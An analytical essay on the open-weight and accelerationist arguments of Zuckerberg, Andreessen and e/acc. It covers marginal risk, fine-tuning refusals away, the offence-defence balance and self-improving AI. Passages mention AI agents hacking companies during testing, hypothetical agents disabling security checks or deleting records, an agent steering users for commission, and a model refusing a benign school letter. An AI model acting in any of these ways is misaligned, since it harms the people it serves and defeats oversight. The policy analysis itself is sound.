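# Open-Weight and Accelerationist Arguments Against AI Regulation and Their Reliance on Strong Defence

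## What are open weights, and what is the argument for leaving them unregulated?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama language models are a well-known example. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a website or a paid connection. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work this way.

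Governments have argued for several years over whether to limit the release of open-weight models, or the development of very capable AI in general. When TIME (2024) covered the dispute in July 2024, two American bills, SB 1047 in California and the ENFORCE Act in Washington, would have limited what companies like Meta could release. The same month, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* that the government should not, for the time being, restrict the wide availability of weights. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) have since asked, in *Where the Weight Lies*, what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* makes the libertarian case against any such ban,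 arguing that the greater risk, for now, is the harm restriction would do to innovation and liberty.

Much of the popular case against restriction comes from five texts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote two of them, and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wrote another two. The fifth is a set of notes from effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022 and wants people to develop technology, AI above all, as fast as possible. These writers disagree about what AI is and what the future is for, but they reach roughly the same conclusions on policy.

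### What a developer gives away

A language model is a very large calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. The computer turns text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result back into text. The weights start out more or less random. In training, the developer runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the output closer to what the developer wants. The trained model's abilities, such as writing sonnets or finding bugs in software, depend on the values of the weights. In *Background*, a chapter of the same 2024 report, NTIA points out that the training data, the model's architecture and the training procedure matter too. But someone who only wants to use the model can do without most of that, given the weights, some fairly ordinary software and a big enough computer.

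The developer of a closed model sees every request and can refuse it, ban the customer, change the model or switch it off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an extreme case from June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Had Anthropic published the weights, it could not have disabled the copies that others had downloaded.

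Publication cannot be reversed, because people who have downloaded the file can go on sharing it even if a hosting site such as Hugging Face deletes its own copy. The French company Mistral released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". NTIA notes, however, that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests can do more than they can against a small model on somebody's laptop. Khawam likewise thinks that export controls can still do some good after publication, provided that governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

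Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. To keep a model from helping with harmful tasks, developers train it to refuse such requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor how people use it. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they no longer apply once the model runs somewhere else. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can undo them by fine-tuning the model, that is, training it further on examples of their own choosing. This takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes safeguards on open weights as relatively easy to remove, and its priorities include testing, before release, what a model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm. Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed,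 since users find wordings that get round the refusals and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Still, NTIA judges that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

The same properties make open weights worth having. A hospital or a bank can run the model on its own machines without sending confidential records to anyone. Researchers can adapt it to a language poorly covered by the original training data, and nobody can cut off any of these users' access to the model.

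Both Zuckerberg and Andreessen call such models "open source", a term from ordinary software that only partly fits. Programmers can read a program's source code, so an outsider can see why the program behaves as it does, fix it and rebuild it. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. As the Cato Institute uses the terms, a truly open-source model would also come with its training data and code, and most of what people call open-source AI does not meet that standard. Critics quoted by TIME added that Llama's licence restricts use too. The difference that matters more for safety concerns repairs. When someone finds a security flaw in open-source software, the maintainers publish a fix and honest users are glad to install it, but a person who downloaded a model for a dangerous ability has no reason to want the repaired version.

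The harm from releasing a model's weights is usually measured by marginal risk, the harm that the release adds to what people could already do without it. NTIA compares the release with closed models, with other technology such as search engines, and with open weights already in circulation, and it counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater on all three comparisons. Meta asked for this sort of analysis in its submission to the agency. The approach is sensible because it avoids blaming open models for providing information that people could already find in a library. NTIA cautions, however, that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. It also notes that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence for holding a model back might appear only after its release. Because each release changes the baseline for the third comparison,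 a long series of releases can add substantial risk in total even if each adds too little to fail the test.

### Who does the harm, and whose aims the model serves

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as a swindler using a model to write ten thousand personalised begging letters. Loss of control is harm from a system that acts against the intentions of the people running it. For example, an AI agent told to cut a firm's computing bill might do so by disabling the security checks, which nobody wanted. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes misuse under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions", and the Singapore Consensus also gives them separate headings.

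Misuse and loss of control are worth separating because their remedies differ. Preventing misuse depends on who has access to the system and what everyone else can do to stop them, while preventing loss of control depends on whether even a careful, well-meaning operator can predict and halt the system. Giving the system to more well-meaning people might help against misuse. It is less obvious why this would help against loss of control, although Zuckerberg argues that it would. The two risks can also overlap. If someone strips the safeguards from a downloaded model and sets it loose to cause havoc, that is misuse, but it also becomes loss of control if the model causes harm he did not intend.

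Alignment, the third term, causes more confusion than the other two. It means getting an AI system to pursue the aims it ought to pursue, but doesn't specify whose aims those are. For example, a man might ask a model to help him write to his elderly aunt so that she will change her will in his favour. A model aligned with its user would write the most effective letter it could, while one aligned with the interests of society, including the aunt's, would at least object to some versions of the request. The developer may also have its own aims, such as protecting its brand.

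Andreessen raised this difficulty in 2023, asking "Whose human values?" as an objection to the entire project. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg sides with the user. He defines alignment as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours", within legal and safety boundaries that he mentions but does not spell out. There is a decent case for this, since a company that builds its own opinions into everybody's assistant has a worrying amount of power. But a model could be perfectly aligned in Zuckerberg's sense and still be very useful to a swindler. Open weights also weaken the boundaries, because whoever runs the model can retrain it as they like.

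### The texts in order

- July 2022: Beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, sets out the principles of effective accelerationism under a pseudonym and rejects top-down control of technology.
- June 2023: Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), dismisses the idea that AI could turn on humanity and accepts that criminals will use it.
- October 2023: Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, declares that any slowing of AI will cost lives.
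- July 2024: Zuckerberg publishes an open letter in favour of open-source AI alongside a new generation of Llama models.
- August 2026: Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, extends the case to superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity.

The texts are connected. Andreessen ends the October 2023 manifesto with a list of "patron saints" that begins with the online handles of two e/acc writers, one of them Beff. Meta's position has shifted somewhat. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, reported that in July 2025 Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason for caution about what the company released. A year later he wrote that restricting the open-source ecosystem would be a mistake and that Meta would soon "resume" releasing some open models.

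### The argument in four steps

Put together, the texts suggest an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. AI does not act against the people who run it.
2. The remaining danger is therefore people who use it for harm.
3. If access is wide, those who would stop harm are stronger than those who would cause it.
4. Governments should therefore not restrict the development or release of AI.

This argument is a reconstruction, and no single text states all four steps. Andreessen's June 2023 essay comes closest. He says outright that AI has no goals. He lists five common fears about AI and accepts only one, that "AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things". His answer is to use AI for defence, but he does not quite claim that wide access is what puts defenders ahead. He thinks access will be wide regardless, because AI is "math and code" and only a totalitarian state could stop its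 spread.

Zuckerberg supplies the missing claim, that defenders will have more computing power and so will get more out of the same models. But he does not accept the first step. He treats human control over superintelligence as an unsolved problem, which he hopes to solve by having many AI systems check one another. Beff relies on almost none of the first three steps. He reaches the conclusion from a general theory that regulation suppresses variety and so slows the growth of civilisation, without reference to attackers or defenders.

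None of these writers is asking for lawlessness. Andreessen relies on existing criminal law, under which hacking the Pentagon and building a bioweapon are already crimes, with or without AI. He opposes restricting the technology itself. Fortune (2023) summarised his demand as freedom for companies to build as fast and aggressively as they wish, along with protection against regulatory capture, in which wealthy firms design rules that only they can meet. His closing plan, as set out in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, includes letting open-source AI spread without barriers. Zuckerberg, whose position is milder, wants frontier laboratories to give the government early access to unfinished models, provided this does not delay their release.

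The second step doesn't fully follow from the first. If AI never acts against its operators, loss of control is no longer a risk, but Bengio and colleagues also count unreliability among the malfunctions, and they have a further category of "systemic" risks, such as effects on the labour market. A model with no aims can still give dangerous medical advice. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that faulty products are nothing new, that courts and customers know how to deal with them, and that they are hardly a reason to stop people downloading a model. Andreessen and Zuckerberg both answer the worry about jobs separately. The gap may therefore not defeat the argument.

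Step 3, the claim that wide access favours defenders, needs the hardest testing. The first two steps, even if they are true, establish only where the danger comes from, not that anyone would be safe, since an AI that faithfully serves whoever runs it also serves malicious people. The other considerations in these texts (the lives that faster progress would save, the rivalry with China, the futility of bans) are reasons to tolerate some harm from misuse. Whether they are good enough reasons depends on how much harm there would be, which is the subject of step 3. The exception is Beff's theory, which a reader would have to accept more or less whole.

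Step 3 is also the vaguest of the four. "Stronger" could mean that defenders have more computers, money or skilled people, and Zuckerberg is probably right that governments and large companies together have more of all these than criminals do. It could also mean that defenders can prevent the harm with the resources available to them. That depends on what researchers call the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to cause a harm with those needed to prevent it. Having more resources does not guarantee a favourable balance. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, made this objection to TIME in 2024, saying that the attacker has to be lucky once and the defender every time, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to deploy.

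## Why does Meta say that widely available AI is safer?

Zuckerberg thinks defenders can cope with attackers because the defenders will be larger. He made this argument in an open letter in July 2024, which Meta published alongside its Llama 3.1 models, and again at much greater length in August 2026. Between the two, Meta stopped releasing the weights of its best models, and it has only partly resumed doing so.

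### The 2024 letter

Zuckerberg divides the harm AI might do into unintentional and intentional. This resembles the split between loss of control and misuse, but his first category is broader, since it includes a chatbot that gives bad health advice as well as a system that copies itself without permission or harms humanity in pursuit of some goal. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* quotes him as writing that unintentional harm "covers the majority of concerns people have around AI". He also puts most of the catastrophic scenarios from science fiction in this category.

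Zuckerberg therefore proposes openness as the remedy for both bad health advice and runaway AI. He argues that outsiders can examine open systems more easily, and the newsletter Transformer noted when the letter came out that he means this to cover loss of control as well. TIME reported that he points to the precedent of open-source software, which he considers more secure because so many people can inspect it.

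The argument is quite good for health advice. Any doctor can put thousands of questions to a downloaded model without the developer's permission, and if the model often makes mistakes, somebody will notice. The argument is harder to apply to a runaway system, because the worrying behaviour might appear only when the model has a long task, access to other computers and nobody watching. A researcher who does find it can warn people but cannot recall the copies. Open weights let outside researchers study a model's internal workings, which they can't do with a closed one, and this may well help somebody learn how to control such systems. But that is a long-run benefit to research, and a particular release could still go badly.

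Zuckerberg never says in the letter that AI lacks goals. He mentions people's worry that systems might pursue goals too far, but calls it futuristic and doesn't discuss it further. Evidence that AI systems can have aims of their own would therefore damage Andreessen's case far more directly than Zuckerberg's.

On intentional harm, he argues that models learn from information already on the internet, so people should ask whether a model lets someone do more harm than they could with Google. This is the idea of marginal risk, using one of NTIA's three comparisons. The comparison works much better for a model that answers questions than for one that carries out the work, since a search engine will find a page explaining a type of software flaw but won't search a particular hospital's payroll system for that flaw. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*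 (2026) advertises the ability to carry out such work, recommending the company's newest open model for long tasks and complex software engineering.

Zuckerberg did not expect the search-engine comparison to hold for ever, because individuals might one day use AI to devise entirely new harms from public information. His argument for that case relies on a balance of power, in which larger actors with more computing power (or "compute") would keep smaller bad actors in check.

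If a bank and a thief have the same model, the bank can afford to run many more copies of it for longer, so it can check its own software more thoroughly than the thief can probe it. Zuckerberg adds the condition that everyone has models of a similar generation, because otherwise a thief with a much better model might beat a bank with many more computers. He thinks open release helps to meet this condition.

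Large defenders may not need published weights, since a government or a big bank can already buy access to the best closed models. The people who gain most are those who can't pay for closed models, can't send their data to an outside company, or would be refused access. They include volunteers who maintain free software as well as criminals whom a closed developer would ban. Zuckerberg could fairly answer that without open models, a few companies would decide which defenders deserve help. That is a real drawback of closed models, but it is a different point from the claim that large defenders will outmatch small attackers.

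This argument does not apply to hostile states, because they have plenty of compute. Zuckerberg addresses these states separately, arguing that closing American models would not keep China from getting the models, because its spies could steal the weights.

### The comparison with Facebook

In the letter, Zuckerberg supports this argument with one example from experience. He writes that Meta's AI systems find and stop threats on its social networks from less sophisticated actors, who often use smaller AI systems. He knows this business well, and in this example a large actor has held off small ones for many years.

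But Meta owns Facebook, and anybody who wants to swindle people there needs an account. Meta can compare each account's posts with those of millions of others and delete any account, including a fake one it missed earlier. Nobody can monitor and delete downloaded copies of a model's weights this way.

On a better reading, I think the comparison largely holds for fraud and spam. The spammers on Facebook were presumably running their own AI systems on their own machines, which Meta couldn't see either, but Meta could see the output once it arrived on Facebook. So perhaps a defender doesn't need to watch the attacker's model if they control the place where the harm occurs. A bank, for example, can see the transfers, and an email provider can see the messages. The same would be true in any business where one well-staffed company runs the place under attack.

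The argument applies less well to a small hospital, which owns its network but lacks Meta's staff, and hardly at all to an infectious disease, which can spread without passing through anyone's servers. Meta can also tolerate fairly frequent failures, because a fake account that lasts a few days usually does limited damage.

### What Meta has released since

Meta began releasing Llama models in February 2023, and according to Fortune (2026) they gave it influence over the wider industry even while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. Zuckerberg never committed unconditionally to open release. Nolan recalls him saying on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe. He also had a commercial reason to release the models, since Meta did not depend on selling access to them and so lost little revenue by giving them away.

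In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a short statement, *Personal Superintelligence*, which said Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sources. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" but did not say which ones, and he repeated that a free society should empower people as much as possible. The statement reads more as a reservation about open-sourcing than a change of mind.

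Meta still kept the weights of its next big model, Muse Spark, private. Llama 4 had disappointed people in April 2025. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent stake in the data company Scale AI, put Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang in charge of AI, and hired researchers on enormous salaries, according to *Life After Llama*. The new group released Muse Spark, its first model, in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had promised the Muse family would include new open-source models. Developers who had built their products on Llama were worried. On the day it released Muse Spark, Meta also announced stricter rules for testing advanced models before release, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

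Meta resumed its open releases on 10 August 2026, the day Zuckerberg published his long essay. It released Muse Glimmer, a fairly small model that runs on a personal computer, and said that the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 would follow within weeks, according to *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (Ars Technica, 2026). In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder, its strongest model so far, which is closed.

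Three days later Meta kept its August promise by releasing Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the promised model. It has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta says that it gave the model extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and that the model met the thresholds in its framework for release. Lambert, a close observer of open models, estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that this training lowered the model's score on a widely used index of ability by only about one point. He also quotes Meta's advice that developers should add their own guardrails.

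It is harder to judge how much the extra training achieves. Meta recommends software for customising Muse Spark Open, and anyone can use the same software to train the refusals away. People adapting a model to Welsh or to tax law need such tools too. But Meta does not say in its announcement whether its testers tried retraining the model for harmful purposes, which would be the informative test for open weights. The licence forbids certain uses, but criminals would presumably ignore its terms. Lambert expects many people to do so and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

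Releasing Muse Spark Open probably poses little marginal risk. Lambert places it behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models whose weights were already public, so anyone who wanted a capable open model for harm already had better options. But the marginal risk is low partly because Meta is not the leading company, and the comparison would be less favourable to Meta if it published the weights of Muse Wonder.

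Meta has chosen not to do that. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports Wang's explanation that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Another, simpler reason may be that Meta now sells access to Muse Wonder and so has revenue to protect, which it did not have in the days of Llama.

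In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that everyone should have models of a similar generation. Meta's present policy instead gives the public weights that are somewhat behind the best, while those who can pay for Muse Wonder, including large defenders, have something stronger. This may well be safer because it gives defenders time to prepare, but that safety would come partly from withholding the best weights.

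### The 2026 essay

In the essay that Meta published in August 2026, Zuckerberg argues that nobody could build a single superintelligence that was benevolent towards everyone, because people want incompatible things and the machine would have to favour some people over others. Instead of trying to perfect one system, he would give a system to everybody and let competing interests check one another, as they do in a democracy or a market.

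He asks the reader to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win cases he deserved to lose. If everyone had such a lawyer, trials would be fairer than they are today, when the richer side can often hire the better lawyer. The argument about cybersecurity is similar. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and everything would become more secure.

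The lawyer example is persuasive, but it depends largely on how courts work. A judge decides the case, both sides must follow the same procedure, and even a brilliant argument has no effect on the other party until there is a ruling, which can be appealed if it is bad. A hacker can act without a ruling. He picks the target and the moment, and the target may not know it is under attack. If superintelligent lawyers could seize the other side's house without going to court, it would be much less clear that giving everyone such a lawyer would make the world more just.

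Zuckerberg's answer for cybersecurity has to be that defenders would repair their systems faster than attackers could exploit them. This could be true, particularly in the long run, when he expects superintelligence to make most of the world's software verifiably secure. But the claim needs its own evidence, which the comparison with lawyers does not provide.

Both examples also leave out the cases in the middle. Zuckerberg compares a world where one person has the technology with a world where everyone does, which makes the first look sinister. Governments that want to restrict open weights mostly propose something in between, such as giving hospitals, banks and software maintainers a powerful model some months before anyone can download it. Zuckerberg himself accepts a version of this when he suggests that the US government might have a period of advantage with new systems.

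The examples also don't depend on open weights. Everybody could have a superintelligent lawyer through an app while the model stayed on Meta's servers. This helps explain how Zuckerberg can call it dangerous for laboratories to keep powerful models for themselves while his own company keeps the weights of Muse Wonder private. Meta sells Muse Wonder to the public, so on his terms it is widely available. The essay mainly argues for wide access, and it supports open weights only to the extent that wide access requires them.

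On misuse, he still argues that defenders will get more out of the same models because they have more compute, and he now adds that they will sometimes have more advanced models too. He says society should make sure that those who keep bad actors in check always have more power and resources than the bad actors do.

That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, where he says that the balance of power should favour individuals over governments and large companies. The defenders in his account of misuse are mostly the police, the armed forces and large companies. He can reasonably say that a state may be stronger than any one criminal and still answer to its citizens collectively, and he admits that democracies always live with this tension. But he doesn't say how much stronger than its citizens the state should be.

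His promise of privacy raises a similar difficulty. He wants a fully private mode for personal agents, in which even Meta could not see people's requests, and NDTV Profit's *Meta AI* mentions a planned product of this kind. He also wants laboratories to help the police find people who misuse their systems, but Meta would have little to tell the police about what people did in private mode. It could still train the model to refuse requests, run automatic filters inside the private system and withdraw the model altogether, so the closed model would keep some advantages over a downloaded one. But Meta would lose the ability to see what users were doing, which made it so effective at policing Facebook.

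### Can adoption show that alignment is solved?

Zuckerberg thinks laboratories have misunderstood alignment by treating it as a way to impose their own values. His example is a leading model that refused to help draft a school's letter to prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. If this happened, his complaint is fair, and it helps explain why he wants alignment to mean serving the user.

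He then argues that people will not give sensitive tasks to an agent they distrust, and that they will distrust an agent that works against their interests. From this he draws the surprisingly strong conclusion that if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He adds that this should be enough to establish the balance of power that safety depends on.

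A billion users will come across failures that a few hundred testers never thought of, and an agent that regularly lost people's money or insulted their relatives would soon lose its customers. Adoption on that scale would therefore be some evidence that an agent lacks common, easily seen faults, and wide use is probably a better test for those faults than any laboratory could run.

Users may trust an agent because they can't see its faults. Suppose an agent books a family's holiday and steers them towards hotels that pay its maker a commission. The family has a pleasant week, never learns about the cheaper hotel next door, and recommends the agent to friends, even though it worked against their interests. Their trust shows only that they haven't noticed a problem, and users will be less able to check an agent's advice as it becomes more superhuman.

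People also adopt things for reasons other than trust, such as price, habit or the fact that everyone else has done so. Meta intends to offer free versions to billions of people. NDTV Profit reports the company's statement that its Muse app has been the most downloaded in the American app stores since its launch in September, although users have questioned how it handles their personal information. Billions of people still use Meta's social networks, even though New Mexico has designated the company a public nuisance over the dangers its platforms pose to children. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column about the essay, notes that designation and points out that Zuckerberg sold the networks with a similar message of empowerment.

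Even if adoption proved that agents serve their users faithfully, some of those users would be swindlers. Zuckerberg would reply that the victims' agents will spot the fraud. That may be right, but safety would then depend on whether the victims' agents outperform the swindlers' agents, which adoption figures do not measure.

Later in the essay he says that by the time billions trust their agents, laboratories will have solved alignment "by definition". This is true if alignment means whatever earns people's trust, but solving alignment in that sense would not mean that people could stop a more capable system that no longer needed their trust.

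### AI that improves itself

Zuckerberg describes a dilemma about AI systems that can improve themselves without human help. A laboratory that refuses to let its AI spend a good deal of compute on improving itself will fall behind. But an AI that is allowed to do so might find ways to get a hundred times more intelligence, or more, out of the same electricity. It could then have more intelligence than everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's compute, and become the single superintelligence that the rest of the essay warns against.

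This is a serious problem for his own claim that defenders are safe because they have more compute. With a hundredfold gain in efficiency, a system running on one per cent of the world's compute would match the other 99 per cent, as long as nobody else had the improvement.

One way out he considers is that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time and their systems might check each other, but he concedes that there is no clear reason to expect those systems to be benevolent. He prefers that Meta and others build enough compute to keep up with self-improvement, and devote the large majority of it to goals that people set. This seems doubtful on his own numbers, because a system that uses compute a hundred times better could have most of the intelligence with a minority of the compute. The plan would work if improvements spread quickly to everybody. Elsewhere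 in the essay he says that rivals copy innovations within months, which supports the plan, but he also says that a lead of even two months is extremely valuable.

Zuckerberg writes here that a self-improving AI is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". He does not regard this as harmful in itself, as long as people keep most of the power. This is surprising because his essay defines alignment as helping each person achieve their goals, and such a system would have no person to serve. It is also hard to reconcile with what he told the *Financial Times* in October, according to NDTV Profit, when he said he was closer to believing that AI can be "engineered with normal guardrails" than that it will "go do its own thing". Perhaps he means that ordinary engineering can contain a system that sets its own goals. If so, people's safety depends on that engineering, and he says very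 little about it.

He does say that laboratories should watch such a system's objectives carefully, check that they can still control it, and coordinate and adjust if it shows any sign of harmful behaviour. This is sensible, and close to what the laboratories he criticises would say. But it requires rivals to slow down together just when one of them may be pulling ahead, and he warns in the same essay that a policy delaying American releases by even a month could add significant risk.

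### The critics, and the best reply to them

Platformer makes the broadest objection, which is that Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of who holds power, when it should also be about whether anyone can control the systems. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, compares superintelligence to the dragons in a television series. When one family had dragons, it ruled by force, and when two sides had them, they fought a ruinous civil war. Nobody proposed giving everyone a dragon to make them safer. The analogy does not settle the question, partly because AI, unlike dragons, can be used to defend as well as attack, but it does show that spreading a dangerous thing around can lead to war instead of a balance of power.

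His more precise complaint is that Zuckerberg never explains what would happen after a harm that nobody can correct by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. The complaint is hard to answer from the essay. On biological risk, Zuckerberg proposes to adjust the strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge, which only makes sense if the early examples are small. Courts and markets do correct mistakes, as he says, but only after the harm has happened.

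In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) report that Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asked how Meta or anyone could control something vastly smarter than themselves, given that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI and to favour tools that people can control. Zuckerberg's implied response is that a pause would leave the technology with whoever ignored it.

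Some of the criticism came from people who like open models. Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told the same reporters that Zuckerberg was right about open-source AI, because people need shared tools to protect things like voting systems from AI hackers. But he objected that if everybody used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit. Billions of agents that one company trained in the same way might also share the same blind spots, which would make them poor at checking one another. Zuckerberg himself says that the balance would be better with several laboratories whose models have different values.

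His strongest reply to all of these critics is that restricting access doesn't remove the danger they describe, because somebody would still have the powerful models. Platformer cites the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 against him, but those agents were running inside OpenAI's own testing environment. No one had downloaded them, and keeping them in a laboratory did not keep them under control. The episode is good evidence against trusting laboratories with secret models, and it supports his demand that outsiders be able to check them. It doesn't do much to support wide release, because a system that its own developer cannot contain would hardly be easier to contain on thousands of other people's machines.

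Zuckerberg also writes that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He says Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them, and he would like other companies to do the same. The directors could use this power to stop Meta from publishing a model's weights, so Zuckerberg accepts that some models may be too dangerous to release. He disagrees with people who want regulation partly about who should make that decision.

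It is a modest check, as he half admits when he describes Meta as a company that its founder controls. Directors may find it hard to overrule a founder with so much say over who sits on the board. The power also concerns releases, but the Meta model that hacked another company did so during testing.

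## What do Andreessen's essays and effective accelerationism assume about AI?

Zuckerberg treats human control of superintelligence as an unsolved problem. Marc Andreessen, in the essay that a16z published in June 2023, denies that the problem exists. His case for leaving AI alone is therefore simpler than Meta's, but it depends on a claim about what AI is. The effective accelerationists, whom he admires, start from physics and don't need that claim.

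### Why Andreessen thinks AI has no goals

Andreessen sees AI as a computer program like any other. It takes input, processes it and produces output, and people own and control it. He calls the fear that AI might decide to kill everyone a "category error", the mistake of giving a thing a property that nothing of its kind could have. He argues that animals fight to survive because, over billions of years, the ones that did so left more descendants. Software has no such history, so he thinks it no more wants to kill people than a toaster does.

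Andreessen's point about evolution is stronger than his comparison of AI to a toaster. People do tend to imagine that a dangerous AI would have the drives of an evolved animal, and anyone who expects a program to want power or fear death should explain where it got the desire. But Andreessen concludes that AI has no goals because it did not get motives from evolution, which follows only if goals can come from nowhere else. Training also favours some behaviour over other behaviour. Whether it produces anything like a goal is a matter for evidence, and Andreessen tries to settle it without any by calling the idea a category error. An AI agent could also do a lot of damage without wanting to hurt anyone.

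Andreessen calls people who worry about dangerous AI unscientific. He asks what hypothesis they are testing, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. These are good questions, but his own claim is also unfalsifiable if he means that AI cannot have goals because it is not alive, since no behaviour, however purposeful, would count against it. He could instead mean that AI systems won't behave as though they had harmful goals. He could test that claim, and would have to give it up if tests showed otherwise.

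The comparison with a toaster also fits poorly with Andreessen's prediction, a few paragraphs later, that AI will probably become the "control layer for everything in the world". If it does, its malfunctions would matter a great deal even if it had no motives.

Andreessen spends a lot of space on his opponents' motives. He thinks some want credit for working on something momentous, some are paid to raise alarm, and some belong to an apocalyptic cult. He borrows a distinction from Prohibition in America, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on principle and bootleggers profited from the ban. In his telling, the Baptists of AI sincerely fear it, while the bootleggers are companies that hope for rules only they can afford to follow. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as a precedent. Its supporters presented it as a cure for banks that were too big to fail, but those banks are now much larger.

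Regulatory capture is a reasonable fear whether or not AI has goals. But it concerns who ends up writing the rules, and a risk can be real even if the wrong people profit from it. Andreessen admits this when he says that the bootleggers win even when the Baptists are right.

### Alignment as speech control

Andreessen's second target is alignment, which he describes as the new name for an effort to decide what AI may say. He compares it with the "trust and safety" work of social media companies, which he says he saw up close. He accepts that every platform has to restrict some content, such as child pornography or incitement to violence. But he thinks that once a system for removing that content exists, governments and activists will inevitably push to extend it. He urges readers not to let "the thought police" suppress AI.

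About a decade of social media is limited evidence for calling the outcome inevitable. The worry is still fair where a company trains an assistant to avoid lawful opinions, and Zuckerberg makes a similar complaint in his story about the school letter.

Andreessen treats alignment only as censorship, but it also means getting an AI to do what its user meant. If a firm asks an AI agent to tidy its customer records and the agent deletes half of them to make them tidier, that is a failure of alignment that has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. He leaves this out because he has already concluded that AI has no aims of its own, so only censorship is left to discuss. The two arguments therefore depend on each other. If capable systems do sometimes pursue aims that nobody gave them, a good part of alignment is ordinary engineering, and his complaint about censorship does not apply to it.

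### The risk he accepts

Andreessen uses standard economics to dismiss fears about jobs and inequality. He argues that cheaper production leaves people with money to spend on other things, which creates new work, and that the owners of a technology get richest by selling it to everyone. He shares only the fear that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments.

Andreessen argues that a ban would be futile because, unlike plutonium, which is hard to obtain, AI is something anyone can learn to build from free courses and published papers. This is persuasive for small models but weaker for the largest ones, because training them takes a huge number of specialised chips, which are much easier to track than ideas. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, later wrote that American export restrictions on chips had probably done some limited good.

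Andreessen also seems to drop the argument when he turns to China. He calls Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all and wants the West to win the race, as Reagan won the Cold War. But if AI is "like air", it is hard to see how any country could dominate it. He could plausibly answer that the basic methods are available everywhere, while the lead in building and using the best systems is still worth having. That would mean the best systems are scarcer than air, and most proposed restrictions concern those systems.

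Andreessen's first proposal for dealing with misuse is to rely on existing criminal law. He says every proposed bad use of AI he knows of is already illegal, and governments can ban any new ones. This is a good answer to the question of what should be a crime. But he also says the aim is to prevent crimes first and prosecute only where prevention fails, and criminal law does little to stop people who don't expect to be caught or don't care.

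So he relies mostly on his other answer, which is to use AI for defence. His one worked example, a good one, concerns fake videos. He would have people and publishers attach cryptographic signatures to genuine material instead of trying to spot fakes. Such a signature is a code that only the real sender could have produced and that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. This works only if people check the signatures, but it would be cheap, and it would keep working as forgeries improved because viewers wouldn't have to detect the fakes themselves.

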